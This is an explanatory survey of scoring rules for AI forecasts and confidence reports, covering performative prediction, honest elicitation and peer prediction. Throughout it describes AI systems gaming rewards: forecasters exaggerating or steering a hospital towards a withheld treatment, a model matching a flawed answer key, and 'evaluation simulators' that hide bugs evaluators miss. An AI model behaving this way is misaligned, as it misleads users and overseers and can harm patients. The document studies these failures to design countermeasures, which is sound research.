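A forecaster can improve by finding better evidence or by turning the same evidence into better probabilities. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. GLM-4.5-Air was trained to search a news archive and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events, usually on several dates per event, with each date's forecast rewarded according to its Brier score. On later events, the model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the score sums the squared errors over all options, and giving every option equal probability would score 0.771.

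The researchers then gave the original and trained models the same articles, with no further searching. The trained model scored about 0.06 better. Every model they tested improved when given the articles the trained model had found instead of those the original model had found, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from how the trained model turned evidence into probabilities. That includes drawing better conclusions from the articles, so the experiment doesn't isolate honest reporting.

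### When the forecast changes the event

Forecasts of open questions might influence the outcomes, unlike forecasts of past events. *FutureWorld* (2026) already trains agents on live questions, using the Brier score once the outcomes are known.

If f(q) is the probability of an event after a forecast of q becomes public, the forecast is self-fulfilling when f(q) = q, meaning that it is accurate once people have reacted to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) uses this as its standard of honesty and shows that strictly proper scoring rules need not reward it.

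A simple model of influence from Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, shows why. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and some voters like to back the favorite, so the chance moves a quarter of the way towards any published forecast. Then f(q) = 0.525 + 0.25q, and 70% is the only self-fulfilling forecast. The expected Brier loss is

(q − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

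The first term measures inaccuracy and the second measures how unpredictable the event is.

| Forecast | Chance after publication | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.006 | 0.199 | 0.205 |
| 90% | 75% | 0.023 | 0.188 | 0.210 |

The best report is 80%, although the forecaster knows that reporting 80% will make the chance 72.5%. Exaggerating makes the forecast less accurate, but it also makes the event easier to predict.

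The same happens with other proper rules. Using the curve G from the construction of proper rules, the expected reward is G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q), and its slope is

G″(q)(f(q) − q) + G′(q)f′(q).

At a self-fulfilling forecast the first term is zero, which leaves G′(q)f′(q). A small misreport therefore improves the expected score unless the forecast has no influence at that point or G is flat there, which for the Brier score happens only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%, the best report is almost never self-fulfilling under mild conditions on how the influence varies. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

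Several forecasts can also be self-fulfilling at once. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9),

so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected loss, 0.09, although the bank is much safer after the first. A forecast of 100% does better than either. It makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected loss of only 0.054.

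### Changing the score

Setting the slope above to zero gives the size of the misreport:

q − f(q) = f′(q) × G′(q)/G″(q).

A developer can shrink the misreport by choosing a rule for which G′/G″ is small. With G(q) = e^(Kq), the ratio is 1/K everywhere. In the election example, K = 25 keeps the misreport to one percentage point, but the rule then penalizes a small error about 22,000 times as heavily near 90% as near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees a small misreport has very uneven penalties. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small.

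This rule also favors the highest self-fulfilling forecast, so the newspaper's AI would still prefer a bank run. Using e^(−Kq) instead would favor the lowest, so a developer would have to know in advance which outcome is better.

Chan's remedy is to audit the forecaster, on the assumption that larger misreports are more likely to fail an audit. If the expected fine is (C/2)(q − p)², where p is the true 70% in the election example, the best report becomes

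0.7 + 0.1/(1 + C).

A C of 1 lowers the report to 75% and a C of 9 lowers it to 71%, but no finite fine lowers it to exactly 70%. Paying a fixed fee instead of a score brings the report to exactly 70%, because the fine is then the only part of the payment that depends on the report. However, the auditor needs some independent knowledge of p, and Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

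Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, remove the reward for predictability directly. If one forecast applies to n similar cases and the event happens in a fraction m of them, the loss is

(m − q)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

On average this equals (f(q) − q)², the inaccuracy column of the table, which is lowest at the honest forecast of 70%. The method requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast, so it could work for a hospital's patients but not for a single election. It also requires that a self-fulfilling forecast exist.

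### Learning from outcomes without trying to influence them

A forecaster that treats the outcome probabilities as fixed has no incentive to exaggerate. For example, a developer might publish forecasts, observe the outcomes, train the model to match them and repeat. In the election example, if the first forecast is 90%, the next three are 75%, 71.3% and 70.3%, approaching the honest 70%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several such procedures settle at or near self-fulfilling forecasts under suitable conditions.

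The starting point can still determine which forecast comes true. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% drifts down to 10%, while one of 70% drifts up to 90%. The model reports its true uncertainty in both cases, but in the second its forecast has helped cause a run.

Training on past outcomes doesn't directly reward a model for influencing the events it forecasts, but *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways a model might come to exploit that influence. For example, the model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever models score best once deployed.

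### Forecasts for each possible action

Sometimes no forecast is self-fulfilling. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. With repeated training, the forecast would swing back and forth. A forecast of exactly 70% has the lowest expected Brier loss, but these patients then don't get the extra care.

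The model can instead forecast the risk for each action, here 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Boeken and colleagues show that such forecasts have a correct value if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. But the hospital sees the result of only one action, so the model can lower its expected loss by steering the hospital towards the action with the more predictable outcome. If both forecasts are accurate, the hospital gives the care and the expected Brier loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the model instead forecasts a 95% risk with care, the hospital withholds the care, so only the accurate 90% forecast is scored and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

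One solution is to reward the model mainly for the patient's survival and add a smaller accuracy score. The patient has an 80% chance of survival with care and 10% without, so an accuracy score worth less than 0.7 can't make the lie worthwhile. The developer has to put a value on every outcome and know roughly how much better the best action is.

### Zero-sum scoring between forecasters

Hudson's alternative, which doesn't need such values, has two or more forecasters each predict the result of every action. Each forecaster receives its own score minus the average score of the others, the same difference that the truthful lottery for contests uses. These differences always add up to zero. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a more predictable action, because doing so raises everyone's score equally.

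The hospital must also compare all the forecasters' predictions and choose the action with the best predicted result. Suppose both forecasters falsely say that the risk with extra care is 95%, so the hospital withholds it. If one switches to the honest 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the honest forecaster beats the other by an expected (0.95 − 0.2)² = 0.56 points, so the two false forecasts aren't an equilibrium. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions can still be wrong, since nobody observes their results.

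The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Under ordinary training, which explicitly rewarded influencing the decision, accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kept improving. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. Manipulation fell fastest when the two forecasters were slightly different versions of the same network, which suggests that small disagreements help. Hudson did not test language models or real events.

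## Whether a well-scored report shows what the model believes

A good score shows that a model's reports fit the outcomes. The claims that the model knows the limits of its knowledge and that it is stating what it believes are stronger, and each needs its own evidence, though people often infer them from a good score.

### Three claims about a report

A model is calibrated if its reported confidence matches how often its answers are correct, and calibration error measures the mismatch directly. A model that always outputs 70% confidence is calibrated if 70% of its answers are correct.

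A model's confidence reports use what it knows if no other information available to it would improve them. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence on every question, but it gives the same answer every time to some questions and varies its answer to others, and it is right more often on the former. Its reports leave out that difference, and a strictly proper score penalizes them for it. But the score alone doesn't show how much information is missing, because nobody knows the best score the model could have reached. Researchers can only look for a better signal in the same model. Ghosh and colleagues found one in the agreement between samples, which had twice the resolution of stated confidence.

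The third claim is that the reports state a belief the model holds. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that some philosophical theories define belief by internal representations and others by its correspondence to behavior. On the first kind of theory, a score can't show whether the model holds the belief, because anyone who writes the same numbers gets the same score. For example, an observer who has watched the model get 90% of arithmetic questions and 50% of history questions right could write those numbers without looking inside the model.

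Proper scoring rules support an indirect argument that a well-scored report shows what the model believes. If a model has a belief p and chooses its report to maximize its expected score, it will report p. This argument assumes that the model has such a belief and chooses its report this way, but training makes high-scoring reports more likely whether or not those assumptions hold.

### What models learn when they predict their own accuracy

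Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, investigated which signal a trained confidence report relies on. They gave ten small open models multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, which the models answered without reasoning first. For each question they recorded two numbers. One was accuracy, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The other was consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are:

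consistency = 1 − entropy / log(number of options).

It is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 if it spreads it evenly.

The researchers then trained a copy of each model, with a probe on its last layer, to predict accuracy before answering. They used squared error against the exact probability of a right answer, so chance in whether a single answer was right added no noise. They tested the models on topics held out from training.

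Before training, the models' written confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. After training, the probe's correlation with accuracy was 0.73. Some of that gain may come from using a probe instead of written confidence.

Although accuracy was the training target, the trained confidence sometimes correlated more strongly with consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, its correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On arithmetic, it was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.12 lower than with consistency on medical and academic questions, and 0.27 higher on arithmetic.

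Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resemble the training questions. The held-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology, were distinct subjects, whereas the held-out arithmetic questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the models had trained on multiplications by longer numbers. When the arithmetic-trained models answered medical or academic questions, their confidence followed consistency too. The further a question was from the training data, the closer confidence was to consistency. The models learned to follow consistency early in training and learned their accuracy on individual training questions only later.

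Consistency can't reveal an error that the model makes confidently every time. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't, but its consistency is 0.88 either way, so a report that depends only on consistency must be the same in both cases. If the favored option is correct on 80% of such questions, the report with the lowest expected loss is about 78%. Those reports are calibrated, yet every repeated error comes with 78% confidence. On a new topic where the favored option is correct only half the time, the report would still be 78%, which may help explain why calibration training transfers only partly to new tasks.

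On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero. This makes sense if the model can't detect these errors. A prediction of 5% would mean the favored option was probably wrong, and a model with that information could do better by picking another option.

To test whether the probe was simply copying consistency from the output layer next to it, the researchers repeated the training with the probe in the middle of the network. The correlation between confidence and accuracy fell to 0.55, and confidence still followed consistency on medical and academic questions. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, but that difference almost disappeared.

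Yax and colleagues compare using consistency to first-person knowledge, because the signal comes from the model's own state. They compare learning how accurate the model is on familiar topics to an outside observer's knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that training can draw on the model's own state. It is weaker evidence about confidence numbers that a model writes after reasoning, because the researchers trained probes on questions answered directly, and the trained copies could no longer answer questions.

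### The probability of passing the grader

A report can use everything the model knows and still describe the wrong event. A proper score elicits the probability of passing the grader, which, as noted earlier, can differ from the probability that the answer is true. Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and also accepts 20% of wrong ones. An answer that is true with probability p then passes with probability

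0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

At p = 0.8 this is 0.76, so the best report is 76%. Reporting 76% has an expected Brier loss of 0.1824, compared with 0.1840 for reporting 80%.

| Probability that the answer is true | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 40% | 48% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 80% | 76% |
| 100% | 90% |

The best-scoring reports overstate p, the probability that an answer is correct, for weak answers and understate it for strong ones. A calibration test that uses the same grader would not detect this. A developer who knows both of the grader's error rates can recover p by subtracting 0.2 from the report and dividing the result by 0.7, provided the rates are the same for all answers. The chance of passing also rises with p, so these errors give the model no reason to change its answer.

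Predictable errors in the answer key give a model a reason to misreport its beliefs. Suppose that, given the model's information, answer X is 90% likely to be true and Y, a popular misconception, is 10% likely, but the grader's answer key lists Y. If the model can predict this, it maximizes a reward of correctness minus Brier loss by answering Y with 100% confidence.

### An impossibility theorem for honest answers

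Friedl and colleagues study how graders' errors affect attempts to train honest systems. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including those about facts its developers can't observe.

Friedl and colleagues represent the system's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, which assigns probabilities to the possible answers. They then define several terms:

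- An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if the system's own model makes it the most likely answer.
- An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator would consider correct.
- A system is robustly capable on a set of situations if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each of them.
- A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on what the developers observe, a way of collecting data, and a learning algorithm. It is indifferent if it might produce any system that is robustly capable on the training situations.

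The first result applies when evaluators make predictable mistakes during training. A system then gets more reward for matching the evaluator's judgments than for being honest, so every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.

The impossibility theorem states that an indifferent training strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system, even if the evaluator would make mistakes only in situations outside training.

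The proof compares an honest system, which aims to say what is true, with an evaluation simulator, which aims to say what its evaluator would conclude. Suppose an engineer trains a system to judge whether programs are correct, and labels every training program accurately. Both systems would give the same answers in training and earn the same reward, so an indifferent strategy could produce either one. When they meet a program whose bug is too subtle for the engineer to find, the honest system reports the bug, while the evaluation simulator calls the program correct.

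The theorem concerns single answers, but the same argument applies to probabilities. If the grader makes no mistakes in training, the probability that an answer is true equals the probability that the grader will mark it correct, so a model that reports the first gets the same Brier score as a model that reports the second. The two probabilities differ only on questions where the grader would err. A strictly proper scoring rule can't distinguish the two models, because it determines the best report only on the questions it scores. Friedl and colleagues make a related point. The theory of scoring rules shows how to reward a forecaster whose goals are already fixed, but training also shapes the goals, and a deployed model keeps answering when no one is scoring it.

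The theorem rules out a guarantee, but doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. A learning algorithm might favor honest systems for reasons other than reward, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn, in which case it would not be indifferent. Developers could also use evidence besides the system's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings. The theorem also requires a situation in which the evaluator errs, so it doesn't apply to questions that people can always check accurately.

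### Reliable reports without beliefs

One reply is that users don't need to know what a model believes. A barometer has no beliefs, but people can plan around its readings if those readings have matched the weather. Someone who relies only on answers given with at least 75% confidence needs to know how often such answers are correct, and anyone with a good answer key can measure that.

Honesty also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes. When the linesmen accurately report that a player is onside, he rules the player offside. His decision is honest, because he believes it, but wrong.

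The reply is convincing where people can keep checking reports on the kind of question they care about. It is less convincing for questions that nobody can grade, because an honest model and an evaluation simulator have identical records on the graded ones. It is also less convincing for unfamiliar topics, where a report that tracks how consistently the model answers will be accurate only if confident answers are right about as often as before. In both cases, a user needs some reason to think that the model's way of producing reports will keep working.

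### Scoring answers against other models' answers

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can score a model's answers by how well they predict the answers of others. Economists call this peer prediction. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely a second model's answer is, both before and after reading the first model's answer. The first model's score is

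log P(second answer | first answer) − log P(second answer).

If the first answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is ln 3, or about 1.10. If a misleading answer lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is about −0.69. The expert gets a log score for its own estimates.

The guarantee assumes that all the models share a prior, meaning the same probabilities for how everyone's honest answers relate to one another. Honest answers and estimates then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. If the priors differ but come from the same population, the equilibrium holds approximately for large enough groups.

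Another equilibrium can still score equally well. If every model swaps its "yes" and "no" answers and the expert knows this, the answers predict one another exactly as well as before, so all the scores stay the same.

To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a judge model with 7 billion parameters.

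Peer prediction worked less well in other tests. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once half or more of the participants were deceptive. A smaller expert was more resistant to deception. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models' priors may differ less in scientific subjects. Alternatively, models may share misconceptions on factual questions, so that an answer repeating one predicts other answers well.

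Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used a related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, to stop a model from changing its answers to please users. The model answers a true/false question many times, and each time it also predicts what share of its answers will be "true". An answer gets a higher reward if it is more common than predicted. For example, if every prediction is 50% and 60% of the answers are "true", each "true" gets a reward of ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 and each "false" gets ln(0.4/0.5) = −0.22. The reward also includes a log score for the prediction, which is highest when the prediction matches the actual share, here 60%.

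After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The improvement disappeared when the researchers removed the reward for predictions.

This method comes closer to targeting belief than the others. Mytsyk and colleagues assume that each response draws a private signal from a truthful belief that the model acquired in training, and they state that this belief may differ from the correct answer. They conclude that honest answers receive more reward than answers that please the user, but only by assuming that this belief exists. Accuracy presumably rose because the model already tended to answer correctly when nobody pressed it.

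Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answer mathematics problems in turn. They treated the last answer as the reference because the model that gave it had the other answers as input. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. It isn't clear that the peer prediction score caused this, because the loss makes each model's own response more likely and gives the most weight to responses that predict the reference poorly.

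The only probabilities these three methods score are forecasts of other responses, which a developer can check without knowing the truth. None of the methods trains a model to state the probability that its answer is correct.

### Calibration from a second model

Kong and colleagues improve a model's confidence estimates without known answers by using a second model that the developer trusts to be calibrated. In their example, the first model gives half of the investments a 10% chance of doubling and the other half a 70% chance, while the reference model gives every investment a 50% chance. The first model's forecasts average 40%, so it can't be calibrated if the reference model is.

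The correction moves the first model's forecasts as little as possible until both models could be calibrated. Under the Brier score, this changes 10% to 20% and 70% to 80%. Suppose the true rates are a and b. They must average 50%, since the reference is calibrated, so a + b = 1. The improvement in expected Brier loss is then

½[(0.1 − a)² − (0.2 − a)²] + ½[(0.7 − b)² − (0.8 − b)²] = 0.1(a + b) − 0.09 = 0.01.

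It is 0.01 whatever a and b are, even if the cases with low forecasts are in fact the more likely ones to double.

Improvement can be guaranteed only if the two models' reports contradict each other. If the first model's forecasts were 30% and 70%, their average would match the reference, and no correction would be guaranteed to help, however wrong the forecasts were. The guarantee also weakens as the reference's own calibration error grows.

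The researchers tested this on models with 8 billion parameters, using each base model as the reference for its post-trained version. They took each model's confidence from the probabilities of its answer tokens. The table shows results on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions. The columns marked "with labels" show results after temperature scaling, which rescales the probabilities using questions with known answers.

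| Model | ECE | ECE with labels | Brier score | Brier score with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.127 → 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.136 → 0.124 | 0.114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.253 → 0.134 | 0.036 | 0.255 → 0.212 | 0.187 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.166 → 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.173 → 0.148 | 0.148 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The correction worked least well for Llama, although its base model had the lowest ECE of the three references, at 0.021. Kong and colleagues explain that this base model gave low confidence unusually often, so its reports were less informative. A reference that gave every option the same probability reduced ECE much less than the real base models did.

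The correction is a fixed table that replaces one report with another, and it doesn't change the model's weights. Ministral's ECE still fell by 87%, so the better score can't be a sign that the model became more honest or learned more about itself.

A developer using this method also needs a reason to trust the reference. Kong and colleagues recommend relying on prior knowledge or testing the reference on a small set of labeled questions. Base models are suitable references for multiple-choice questions answered directly, but Nakkiran and colleagues found that these models lose their calibration when they reason step by step on mathematics, so a developer would need a different reference for that task.
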